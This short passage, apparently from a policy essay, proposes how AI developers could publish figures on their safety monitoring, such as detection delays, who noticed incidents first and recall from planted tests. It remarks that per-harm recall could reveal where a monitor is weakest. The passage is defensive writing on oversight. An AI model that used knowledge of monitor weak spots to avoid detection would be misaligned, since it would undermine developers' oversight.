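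Developers could publish more useful figures without exposing anyone's conversations. For each quarter, they could report how many incidents were found within seven, 30 and 90 days of first occurrence, who noticed them first, and the recall and median alert time from planted tests. Publishing recall for each kind of harm might show attackers where the monitor is weakest, so a developer could reasonably publish only overall recall and give the breakdown to outside auditors.
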